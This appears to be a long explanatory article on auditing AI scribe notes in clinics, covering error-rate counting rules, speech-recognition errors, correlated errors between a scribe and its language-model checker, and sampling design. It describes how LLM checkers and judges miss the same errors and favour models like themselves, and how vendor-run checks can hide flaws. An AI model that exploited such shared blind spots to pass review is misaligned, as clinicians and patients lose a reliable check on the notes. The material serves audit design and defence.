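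The evaluators found fabricated content from 9 of the 20 vendors, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Notes from 12 vendors had a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. For missing details about the patient's mental health, the report has two figures: 17 vendors missed some in at least one test, and 6 did so in both. The same evaluations thus support three different rates:

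| Counting rule | Missed mental health details |
| --- | --- |
| Vendors that missed some in either test | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Vendors that missed some in both tests | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Tests in which a vendor missed some | 23 of 40 (58%) |

The last row follows from the other two, since 11 vendors failed one test and 6 failed two.

Counting a vendor as failing if it makes an error in any test also makes the failure rate rise with the number of tests. If every vendor's scribe made a certain error in 20% of its notes, 36% of vendors would show the error at least once in two tests, and 89% would in ten. An audit that reports the share of clinicians with at least one unsupported statement has the same problem, because clinicians with more audited notes have more chances to have one.

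Ontario's evaluators and Augnito's second judge would probably disagree about some sentences. The evaluators treated an unmentioned referral for therapy as fabricated, while Augnito's judge accepted an unmentioned referral to a specialist. The evaluators also objected to "no masses found", which nobody had discussed but which might be acceptable under a standard that allows customary summaries of normal findings.

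The scribes may have looked better than they are because the vendors generated the notes offline. Vendors signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. Accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points, with no minimum, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

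The responsible minister replied, according to Mondaq, that the errors arose during testing and that doctors oversee everything the scribes produce. Mondaq also quotes Will Falk, a health policy fellow, who said that the industry had known for years that scribes from 2024 hallucinated and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician's review. Neither reply disputes the counts. Both concern signed notes, but no treating clinician had corrected the text examined in the Ontario tests, the census or the Augnito study. An audit of signed notes against recordings could test whether doctors catch these errors. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the Auditor General's recommendations include live demonstrations and a required confirmation of review, and the government says it has already acted on some of the recommendations.

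### Whether one standard is correct

*Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that there is a right standard and that literal checking is a mistake. A clinical note is an interpretation of the visit, so a reviewer who demands the patient's own words will penalise competent work. If developers train scribes to satisfy such reviewers, the notes may become literal and less useful. The study also relies on the close match between the second judge's rate and that of its human annotators.

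That argument works against the crudest form of literal checking, since treating a drug's generic name as an error serves no sensible purpose. It is a weaker case for one particular alternative, because the match with the annotators is only between averages, and Bergman's ten clinicians show that people applying their own judgement can disagree widely.

Fox and colleagues take the opposing view that neither of their standards is more authoritative than the other, and that a rate can be interpreted only alongside the method that produced it. Published audits give good reason for this view. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three earlier audits, but 23.1% in the census. The census included a thorough search for omissions, but its reviewers rejected most of the candidates. A model re-examined 40 of those rejections and attributed 10 to the missing fact appearing elsewhere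 in the note. Another audit might have counted all 10 as omissions, because a clinician who reads the relevant section wouldn't find the fact there.

Studies also use different denominators. Kuhn mentions one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of key clinical elements. Because the first counts notes and the second counts elements, the figures don't contradict each other, and neither contradicts the census. Fox and colleagues compared their result with that of the one audit that also counted notes with an omission, and the two were close, at 15.4% and 18%. This may be a coincidence, since the two used very different reviewers.

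Some reviewing standards suit a given purpose better than others. An audit of documented services can use an outside definition of each service, which a general search for errors lacks. The PHQ-9 has nine items, whatever the reviewer thinks of the clinician's manner, so a standard that accepts two items is wrong for the statement "PHQ-9 completed".

How auditors treat doubtful cases should depend on the consequences of a finding. If it could lead to criticism of a clinician, the clinician should get the benefit of the doubt. If it only leads someone to listen to the recording again, a lower threshold is better, because a false alarm wastes just a few minutes. An audit can use the lower threshold to select cases and the higher one to count errors, provided that it never reports the share of cases selected as the error rate.

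### What an audit report has to publish

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own notes, but Fox and colleagues point out that it sets no standard for producing such a rate. Until one exists, readers can interpret an audit only if it includes the following.

| What to publish | What readers can't tell without it |
| --- | --- |
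| The review instruction, word for word, and the rule for doubtful cases | How serious or certain a mismatch had to be |
| The minimum evidence for each service | Whether a passing remark counted as counselling |
| Which services and errors the audit looked for | Whether an absent error was rare or simply outside the search |
| The number of visits, notes and documented services, with the count for each verdict | What the percentage is a share of |
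| The rule for merging repeated findings | Whether one mistake counts several times |
| Whether reviewers checked drafts or signed notes, and used audio or transcripts | Whose errors the rate includes |
| Who or what reviewed the cases, with model versions, dates and settings | Whether anyone could repeat the audit |
| How many cases people checked, whether they saw the flag first, and how often they agreed | Whether the human check could have failed |
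| Who paid for the audit and what they sell | Who benefits from a high or low rate |

Fox's census meets most of these requirements, but it ran only once, so nobody knows how much its count would vary if the same models reviewed the same notes again. A clinic can measure this variation in its own audit by repeating part of the review unchanged.

The report should also give the result under a second standard. This is cheap when a model does the reviewing. Model calls for the census of 565 notes cost about $530, and a second standard only requires a new review of the cases the audit has already found. Human reviewers only need to mark each doubtful case as they go.

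A clear result might read like this invented example: "We checked 400 documented services in 180 signed notes against the audio. We could not settle 60 of them. Of the other 340, 34 (10%) were unsupported when we gave the clinician the benefit of the doubt, and 51 (15%) when we did not." A reader who disagrees with the auditor about doubtful cases can still use these figures, but could not use a report that gave only the 10% figure.

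## When the checker shares the scribe's errors

A consistency checker adds little evidence if it goes wrong on the same statements as the scribe. That can happen for four reasons:

- the scribe and the checker work from the same faulty transcript
- they run on the same language model, or on related ones
- both treat the same clinical inference as too obvious to need evidence
- the scribe's vendor also runs or tunes the checker

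Fixing one source of shared errors often does nothing about the others. For example, a clinic may buy its checker from a different company but still feed it the scribe's transcript.

### Words the transcript loses, changes or invents

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

The error rate depends heavily on who is speaking and in what language. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (Schuster, Trögele and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 recognisers on simulated German consultations, and some of the best had error rates below 3%. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic voices to read news articles in three languages, then transcribed the audio. *MedWER* (2026) includes a test of recognisers on the doctors' side of the PriMock57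 mock consultations.

| Speech | Word error rate | Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated German consultations, best systems | Under 3% | Schuster and colleagues |
| English news, synthetic voice | 7.3% | Aristombayeva and colleagues |
| Russian news, synthetic voice | 9.1% | Aristombayeva and colleagues |
| Kazakh news, synthetic voice | 34.0% | Aristombayeva and colleagues |
| British mock consultations, a recogniser specialised in medical dictation | 42.8% | *MedWER* |

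The Kazakh figure is partly due to the synthetic voice mispronouncing names. The last row shows that a recogniser built for medical dictation can fail on conversation. General-purpose recognisers did better on the same consultations, but their error rate was 4.2 to 5.0 percentage points higher for medical words than overall.

Recognition accuracy also varies by accent within a single language. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers fourteen English accents, and even recognisers with good average accuracy did much worse on some accents than on others. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) reports that recognition is much worse for people who stutter or whose speech is slurred by illness. Transcript-based audits will therefore be least reliable for some of the patients whose notes most need checking.

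A transcript with a low word error rate can also contain serious mistakes, because the rate counts every word equally. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, had two clinicians compare 298 patient utterances with a speech recogniser's transcripts. Most of the differences had no clinical impact, and the word error rate poorly predicted which ones did. Turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" changes one word but reverses the meaning.

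Noise can cause this kind of error without raising the word error rate much. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background sound to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with the recogniser Whisper, and had the same language model write structured notes from each transcript. Steady noise, such as office or traffic noise, raised the word error rate by 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. In one case, Whisper dropped the "don't" when a patient said she didn't see a larger rash. In another, it changed "two hours" of intense pain to "two days". A language model graded the notes, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

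Recognisers also output sentences that nobody said. In the transcript of a noisy version of one consultation, a patient's complaint about her ankle continued with "Have you noticed blood in your stool at all? I take Metformin." Neither sentence had been spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained invented content, which was more common in recordings with long pauses. Clinical visits have many such pauses, for instance while the clinician listens to a chest or the patient fills in a form.

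Even a clean-looking transcript may be inaccurate by design. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of eleven dictation systems, found that some clean-up settings wrote what the speaker meant rather than every word said. Such a setting might delete "About the smoking... no, let's leave that today" as a false start, but an auditor needs the full wording.

### What a transcript-only checker has to approve

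Suppose a clinician tells a patient, "I'm not going to tell you to stop smoking today," and the speech recogniser drops the "not". The scribe reads the faulty transcript and writes "Advised to stop smoking". A checker using the same transcript sees that the clinician appears to give this advice, quotes the line accurately and returns "supported". The program that confirms quotations also passes it, because the quoted words are in the transcript where the checker said they were.

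The checker has worked correctly, since the note matches the transcript. A more capable model would do no better unless something else in the conversation revealed the mistake. If 20 of every 100 false statements come from the transcript in this way, a checker that has only the transcript can catch at most 80.

Jiang and colleagues tested a safeguard of this type. One instance of the model had to attach a verbatim quotation to each safety-relevant entry, another instance removed unsupported content, and a simple program discarded any quotation that was not in the transcript. In heavy noise, this reduced the number of unsafe notes because the system left out claims it could not support. But the safeguard would accept "takes metformin" in the ankle patient's note, because the transcript contains the invented sentence.

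The opposite error can count against a clinician. If the recogniser drops the only sentence of smoking advice, a faithful scribe leaves it out of the draft. The clinician may notice and add "counselled on quitting" by hand, and the checker will then flag a true statement as unsupported. A person who listens to the recording can confirm that the advice was given.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

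Clinics might hope to solve the problem with a second checker. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Let p1 and p2 be their chances of missing a false statement, and let r be the correlation between their misses. An r of 0 means that one checker's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both miss equally often, an r of 1 means that they miss exactly the same statements. Then

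chance that both miss = p1 × p2 + r × √[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)]

If two checkers each miss 10% of the false statements and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. That is still better than the 10% one checker would miss alone, but it is 5.5 times the rate for independent checkers.

The clinic can't tell which situation it is in from how often the two agree on ordinary notes. The table assumes 10,000 documented services, 1,000 of them false. Each checker misses 10% of the false services and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. The two checkers' wrong flags are independent of each other.

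| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statements that both catch | 810 | 855 |
| False statements that only one catches | 180 | 90 |
| False statements that both miss | 10 | 55 |
| Agreement on all 10,000 | 94.7% | 95.6% |

The more dependent pair of checkers agrees more often, by less than one percentage point, even though it jointly misses 55 errors, compared with 10 for the other pair. Most agreement comes from true statements that both checkers accept. The 55 joint misses also count as agreement, and nobody can tell them from correct verdicts without knowing which statements are false.

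Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared errors. In the scribe census, the two model families that Fox and colleagues used as reviewers agreed on 86.2% of candidate errors, with a kappa of 0.44. Chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Kappa measures how far the reviewers' verdicts coincided, whether right or wrong, so two checkers that made exactly the same errors would have a kappa of 1.

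### How strongly models' errors correlate

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors among 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

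Later studies looked at models working as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task close to checking a note: deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, measured in the same way as r above. A standard formula converts this to a number of independent votes:

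effective votes = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

The judges shared false alarms as well as misses. When all nine were wrong, it was most often because they reported a contradiction where most people saw none. Checkers with correlated errors could therefore all flag a true statement in a clinician's note as false.

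Newer models are more accurate, but their errors may not be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google were with each other (0.40).

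A weaker model can make more independent errors. The errors of frontier models and small open models had an average correlation of just 0.07. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, which cancels most of the benefit. Applying the joint-miss formula to the averages gives a 5.5% chance that two frontier models are both wrong on an item, compared with 4.8% for a frontier model paired with a small one. The small model would also raise many more false alarms.

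Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised decision models and found that errors were correlated across both types and across vendors.

None of these studies tested checkers on clinical notes. Kohli's task is the closest, because the judge was given both texts, but those texts were short and nonmedical. The correlations show that independence is a poor default assumption, and a clinic would have to measure r on its own notes.

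### Judges that favour similar models

A checker may also be more lenient towards text from a model like itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions).

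Kim and colleagues found similar favouritism towards models from the judge's own company, and explained how it can arise without any preference for a particular style. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks down right answers to questions it would get wrong.

These judges had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas a checker has a transcript. The transcript should reduce the effect, because the checker can look up whether anyone gave the advice. It probably doesn't eliminate the effect, since the checker still has to decide whether a vague remark counts as advice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, argues that a judge may give high scores to clinical text from a model in its own family because both models have the same gaps in knowledge. The argument is plausible, but the review doesn't measure the effect.

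No study appears to have measured how strongly an ambient scribe's errors correlate with those of its checker. One way would be to test the checker on statements that people had confirmed were false by listening to the audio, some written by a scribe built on the checker's own model family and some by scribes built on others. If the checker missed more of its own family's errors, after matching them for type and difficulty, the difference would measure how much the shared model family weakens the check. A clinic could do this only if it knew which model its scribe used, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed models.

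### Inferences that seem too obvious to check

The scribe and the checker can make the same error even if they run on unrelated models, because both were trained on medical text, in which a smoker's visit often ends with advice to quit. A scribe may therefore turn a remark about the patient's cough into "counselled on smoking", and a checker may accept it for the same reason.

Speech recognition can make the same mistake a step earlier. Recognisers use context to choose between words that sound alike, which usually helps. But *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, cites research in which a recogniser hid real mistakes in the audio by transcribing the intended words instead. In a clinic, a recogniser that did this might turn a mumbled, incomplete questionnaire item into the standard wording. The scribe and the checker would then both find good evidence in the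 transcript that the clinician asked the item in full.

A clinician who reviews notes may also read routine advice into a recording, for the same reason the model does. Replacing one model with another, or with a person, therefore only partly removes the dependence between the checker's errors and the scribe's. Written minimums for each service help more, because they require every reviewer to find the advice itself in the recording.

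### When the vendor runs the checker

A vendor that checks its own scribe's notes usually knows the product best and has the easiest access to the audio. It also chooses the checker's model, instruction and threshold, and may choose which notes to test. The Augnito study showed that those choices can change the measured error rate severalfold. A vendor could prefer a lenient checker for honest reasons and still end up with a rate that helps its sales.

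The more thoroughly a vendor uses a checker to correct drafts before sending them to the clinic, the less the clinic can learn about the notes from a clean result on the same checker. Suppose the drafts have 100 false statements. The checker catches 90, the vendor's software removes them, and the other 10 reach the clinic. If the clinic then audits the notes with the same checker, it will find almost none of the 10, because they are the ones the checker already missed. A separate checker that also missed 10% of errors, but independently of the first, would find about 9.

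Clinics often have little evidence of a scribe's accuracy beyond the vendor's own error rate. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed staff at four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India, and found that each used its own private data and measures. The results can't be compared, so hospitals that want to buy a scribe have no independent basis for choosing one. The study covers few organisations in one country, but a clinic anywhere would have the same difficulty if its only error rate came from the vendor.

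### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Same transcript | Related models | Same inference | Vendor's stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second speech recogniser | Partly | No | No | No |
| Model that hears the audio | Partly | Only if from another family | No | No |
| Checker from another family | No | Partly | Slightly | No |
| Planted errors | Measured, not removed | Measured, not removed | Measured, not removed | Only if someone else plants them |
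| Blinded human listening | Yes, apart from what the microphone missed | Yes | Partly | Only if the vendor doesn't run it |
| Auditor with no stake in the vendor | No | No | No | Yes |

**A second speech recogniser** transcribes the same audio, and the auditor compares the passages that matter in the two transcripts. If only one transcript includes the clinician's advice to stop smoking, a person listens to that part of the recording. This should catch many dropped words. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, some recognisers left out a large share of whispered words that others transcribed.

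The comparison misses other mistakes because the systems share them. All eleven systems in that study made certain errors with Saudi and Emirati Arabic. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people marked the words that seven recognisers invented when transcribing company earnings calls. Thirteen words and phrases, including "okay", "yeah" and "thank you", were on every recogniser's list of inventions, and "yes" was on all but one. In an audit, an invented "yeah" after a screening question would look like the patient's answer. The study compared lists of phrases, so it doesn't show how often two recognisers invent the same word at the same moment. It also used clips on which the recognisers disagreed, which leaves out clips where they all made the same mistake.

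Recognisers from different developers are the better choice. Three versions of Whisper had very similar lists of invented phrases, while the list from Nvidia's Parakeet differed most from the others. For less common languages, one recogniser suited to the language may be more useful than two general ones. On the Kazakh audio, a model trained for that language had an error rate just over half of Whisper's.

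**A model that takes audio as input** doesn't need a transcript, so it can detect a "not" that the recogniser dropped. But *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two such models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral, also produced fluent content that was not in the recording. Aristombayeva and colleagues asked models that accept audio to detect altered news stories, and when given audio, none did better than always giving the most common answer. The task was harder than an audit because the models had no original story to compare against. Before relying on an audio model, a clinic should test it on passages where a person has found errors in the transcript.

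A checker from another model family is easy to arrange and removes some favouritism, but the results for frontier models suggest that switching to another company's model may do little to reduce shared errors. The clinic should test candidates for the second checker on known errors and choose the one that catches the most errors the first checker missed. This matters more than the candidate's overall accuracy or which company made it.

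**Planted errors** are false statements that the auditor adds to copies of notes to see whether the checker finds them. They are useful because the auditor knows the right answer, and each type of dependence needs its own kind of error:

| Dependence | What to plant | What to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same transcript | Delete a "not" from the transcript and write the note to match, leaving the audio unchanged | Checkers with and without access to the audio |
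| Related models | The same false statement, worded by the scribe's model and by a clinician | How often the checker misses each version |
| Same inference | Advice that would be usual for this patient, and advice that would be unusual | How often the checker misses each kind |
| Vendor's stake | Errors that the vendor has never seen | The catch rate that the vendor claims and the one that the auditor finds |

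Planted errors also allow the auditor to calculate r. Suppose she plants 200 errors, each of two checkers misses 20, and both miss the same 11. The joint-miss rate is 11 / 200 = 5.5%, and

r = (0.055 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The 95% confidence interval for the joint-miss rate is about 3% to 10%, so 200 errors are enough to rule out the 1% rate expected from independent checkers. With 20 planted errors, she would expect 0.2 joint misses from independent checkers and 1.1 from these, a difference too small to detect.

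Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, especially if a language model writes them. Errors that people have already found in the clinic's own notes make better templates. The altered notes must stay out of patients' records, and the auditor should keep the set private, because a vendor that saw it could tune its checker to those errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach for judges in general, using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

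**Blinded human listening** does the most to keep an audit from repeating the scribe's errors. The reviewer listens to the audio and lists the services before opening the note, without knowing the checker's verdict. The recordings have to include a random sample of visits in which every checker returned "supported", because those visits contain the errors that all the checkers missed. The number of recordings needed depends on how precise an estimate the clinic wants.

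People can identify invented words consistently by listening to the audio. In the *HALAS* study, pairs of annotators did so with a kappa of 0.87. They often found errors in the reference transcripts that came with the recordings, so an auditor should not assume an existing human transcript is correct without listening. Even the arbitrator who settled the annotators' disagreements could not clearly make out the words in 14% of the clips, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

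There is also some evidence that people make less similar mistakes than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from listening to a consultation, though, and reviewers trained together may share more errors than strangers.

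**An auditor with no stake in the vendor** can choose the sample, keep the planted errors secret and publish a result the vendor dislikes. She should not receive payment from the vendor or need its approval to publish. She may still depend on the clinic, which may want a low unsupported rate to protect its quality scores. An outside auditor can also have every technical problem described above. If the vendor supplies only transcripts, she will approve the same false statements as the vendor's own checker.

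### When a same-family checker is still useful

A checker from the same model family as the scribe can still find real errors. If a person confirms a flag against the recording, it doesn't matter which model raised it. The checker is less reliable when it passes a statement, because it may share the scribe's error, so it is more useful for choosing which recordings to listen to than for certifying notes.

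A second look by the same model can also produce new findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a 52.2% overlap between the defects reported in two reviews by the same model. The scribe's task also differs from the checker's. When summarising a whole visit, the scribe may leave out the clinician's retraction of some advice, which the same model would notice if asked directly whether the clinician gave that advice.

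Shared blind spots matter less for statements that the scribe didn't write. If a template or the clinician added "counselled on quitting" after the draft, there is no scribe error for the checker to repeat, and it can search the transcript for the advice as well as any other model of similar ability. A clinic that has kept the scribe's drafts can identify these statements and rely on a checker from the same model family more for them than for statements the scribe wrote. Transcript errors can still cause the checker to make mistakes in both cases.

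## Drawing the sample and estimating the rate

The unsupported rate is the number of unsupported services divided by the number of services reviewers checked. A clinic usually wants the rate to describe many more notes than reviewers have checked against recordings, which works only if the checked notes were chosen at random.

### Population, unit and frame

The population is every note the auditor wants to describe, for example all notes signed between January and March that document smoking advice. The unit is whatever receives one verdict, here one documented service in one note. The sampling frame is the list she draws from. HHS OIG's *Statistical Sampling* (2018), a guide for state units that investigate Medicaid fraud, warns that an estimate applies only to the frame, even if the population of interest is larger.

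An auditor can build the sampling frame by searching billing codes or the text of notes. Searching codes is quick but finds only services for which the clinic claimed credit. A text search also finds uncoded statements but misses unusual wording. If she uses both, she has to remove duplicates before the draw, because a note listed twice has twice the chance of selection.

HHS OIG also recommends numbering the frame and saving a copy of it with the random seed, the number the software uses to generate the selection. Anyone can then repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the notes by hand.

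Auditors should not change the sample once they have drawn it. If a reviewer replaces a muffled recording with a clear one, the sample shifts toward visits that are easier to judge. Stopping early because the first ten notes look bad can also invalidate the estimate, since standard formulas assume a fixed sample size.

### Visits without a recording

Many notes in the population never reach the frame. The numbers in this example are invented.

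| Notes that document smoking advice | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All signed notes from the quarter | 4,000 |
| Clinician did not start the scribe | −1,500 |
| Patient declined, or asked the clinician to stop recording | −150 |
| Recording failed | −50 |
| System deleted the audio before the draw | −300 |
| Notes left in the frame | 2,000 |

Suppose 11.5% of the 2,000 notes in the frame are unsupported, as are 20% of the 2,000 notes outside it. The rate for all 4,000 is then 15.75%, but listening to more recordings from the frame would not reveal this.

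Clinicians' own choices probably account for most missing recordings. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that 20.1% of visit notes included ambient scribing within eleven weeks of a launch to more than 2,400 clinicians. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, only 32% of scribe users recorded more than half of their visits.

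Patients refuse less often. Medical Economics (2026) reports that under 10% declined in a trial at UCLA. Scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, reported that no more than 10% of patients declined, although only 63% of these users routinely asked. Equipment causes some losses too. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small palliative care pilot, two of 22 attempts to use a scribe failed technically and clinicians abandoned one for hygiene reasons.

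The visits that clinicians record also differ from those they don't. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) studied 10,344 visits to an emergency department at Stanford, where physicians decided for each patient whether to use the scribe. They used it for 18.2% of visits. The patients in those visits were younger and less acutely ill, and 30% of them had a telemedicine visit, compared with 10.2% of the others. Some physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* avoided mentioning the scribe at sensitive appointments, which may be where clinicians screen for depression or discuss alcohol.

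Sampling only recorded visits could bias the error rate in either direction. The scribe can introduce errors into the notes for these visits, but clinicians who know a recording exists may take more care. Deleting audio probably makes the rate look too low because it excludes notes signed late, which depend on older memories. For example, if the system deletes audio after 30 days, a note signed on day 35 can't be in the sample.

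The auditor can correct for differences that the clinic has on record. Suppose 5% of notes from telemedicine visits and 15% of notes from other visits are unsupported. With the Stanford proportions, the recorded visits alone would give a rate of 12.0%. Telemedicine made up 13.8% of all visits in the study, so weighting the two groups by their true shares gives 13.6%. She can do the same for age or clinician. Weighting can't correct for a difference nobody wrote down, such as what the patient was reluctant to discuss, so the audit report should state what share of the population had a usable recording.

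### Who draws the sample, and when

Clinicians and managers whose scores depend on the result shouldn't choose which notes to audit. In Oregon's Medicaid incentive programme, for example, the state draws the sample and the organisations that earn the incentives review the charts (Oregon Health Authority, *CCO Incentive Measures*, 2025).

Oregon can draw its sample after the year ends because charts are kept, but an auditor who needs recordings has to draw hers as the visits happen, before the recordings are deleted. One method is to exempt the recordings of a random share of each week's visits from deletion, wait for the clinicians to sign their notes, and keep in the sample the visits whose notes document the service. The share should be the same every week. If she took 20 notes every week instead, a note from a quiet week would have a higher chance of selection than one from a busy week.

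Clinicians shouldn't learn which visits are in the sample until they have signed the notes. The auditor should save a copy of each note as soon as it is signed, so that later amendments don't change what she is checking.

### How many notes to check

The right number depends on whether the auditor wants to detect a problem or measure it.

**To detect a problem**, she needs enough notes to make it unlikely that she would miss it by chance. If 2% of notes are unsupported, each randomly chosen note has a 98% chance of being fine, and the chance that all n are fine is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one unsupported note, she needs

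0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

She therefore has to check 149 notes. If she finds no unsupported notes, the rate may still be above zero, but a rate of 2% or more would probably have produced at least one. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every unsupported note they check. If they recognise only 90%, they would find a true rate of 2% as 1.8%, and she needs 165 notes.

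**To estimate a rate**, she chooses how wide a margin she can accept. For a 95% confidence interval,

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate and d is the margin. With an expected rate of 15% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.05² = 195.9, or 196 notes. If she has no idea of the rate, HHS OIG recommends assuming 50%, which requires the largest sample. For the same margin she would then need 385 notes.

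These formulas treat each note as a separate piece of evidence. Notes by one clinician tend to resemble each other, because a clinician with a false sentence in her template will have it in many notes. The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures this as the share of the variation in verdicts that lies between clinicians. If the auditor picks clinicians at random and then takes m notes from each, she multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

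design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten notes per clinician and a correlation of 0.1 between notes by the same clinician, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Multiplying the unadjusted sample size of 195.9 by 1.9 and rounding up gives 373 notes. Sampling more clinicians, with fewer notes from each, reduces the total.

| Notes per clinician | Design effect | Notes needed | Clinicians needed |
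| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 275 | 55 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 373 | 38 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 569 | 29 |

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and an estimate from a pilot audit should replace it. Preiksaitis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 for the time physicians spent on documentation. Documentation time is a different quantity, but if unsupported statements clustered as strongly, an audit sampling ten notes per clinician would need to check 884 notes in total.

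An auditor doesn't always have to make this adjustment. HHS OIG points out that relationships between items matter only if they affected how the sample was selected. If she draws 196 notes at random from the complete frame and wants the rate for that frame alone, 196 are enough, even if several come from one clinician. In the same guide, OIG accepts that a statistician who models how the notes were produced has to account for these relationships. An auditor would need such a model to apply her result to next year's notes or to clinicians outside the frame.

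### Sampling rules in existing health-care audits

HEDIS, the NCQA's set of quality measures for health plans, has long used samples of medical records. In its "hybrid" method, a plan draws a sample of eligible members, looks for the service in insurance claims, and checks the charts of members without a matching claim. The rate is the total number of services found in claims and charts, divided by the sample size.

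For care around childbirth, the Oregon Health Authority follows HEDIS and draws 411 cases for each organisation. That gives a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points for a rate of 50%, or 3.5 points for a rate of 15%. For screening on housing, food and transport, the Authority draws 1,067 members, which reduces the margin to 3 points for a rate of 50%.

An auditor can use these sample sizes but should not follow the same order of review. A HEDIS reviewer opens charts only where a claim is missing, so she can add care that the claims left out but doesn't check whether the care behind an existing claim took place. An audit of documented services has to check the cases already credited with the service.

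Federal auditors have looser rules on sample size. HHS OIG recognizes no minimum size for a valid sample, but it warns that samples under 30 may be hard to defend, and its audit group requires extra approval for samples of fewer than 100. In one of its examples, investigators reviewed 50 of a physician's 2,100 claims and estimated an overpayment of $68,955, with a 90% confidence interval from $56,417 to $81,492. When the interval is too wide for the estimate to be reliable, the government can claim the lower limit instead.

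Providers who report their own potential fraud must sample at least 100 units but don't have to reach any particular precision, according to Charles River Associates' *Health Care Fraud Self-Disclosure Protocol* (2021). *OIG RAT-STATS Response Strategies to Government Audits*, from a compliance publisher, gives a stricter rule, under which relying on a point estimate requires 90% confidence and a margin of error of 25% of the estimate. For an unsupported rate of 15%, that margin is 3.75 points, and an auditor would need 246 notes to reach it.

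### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

A simple random sample gives every note in the frame the same chance of selection. It is easy to explain and defend, but it may include very few notes on a rare service such as advance care planning.

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the frame into groups, such as clinics or services, draws at random from each, and weights each group's rate by its share of the frame. Stratifying guarantees enough notes from a small group, but taking equal numbers from unequal groups can make the overall estimate less precise. HHS OIG describes a team that drew 35 claims from each of three groups, one of which made up 90% of the frame. If the other two groups were equal in size and 15% of the claims in every group were in error, the margin of error would be 10.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a simple random sample of 105 claims.

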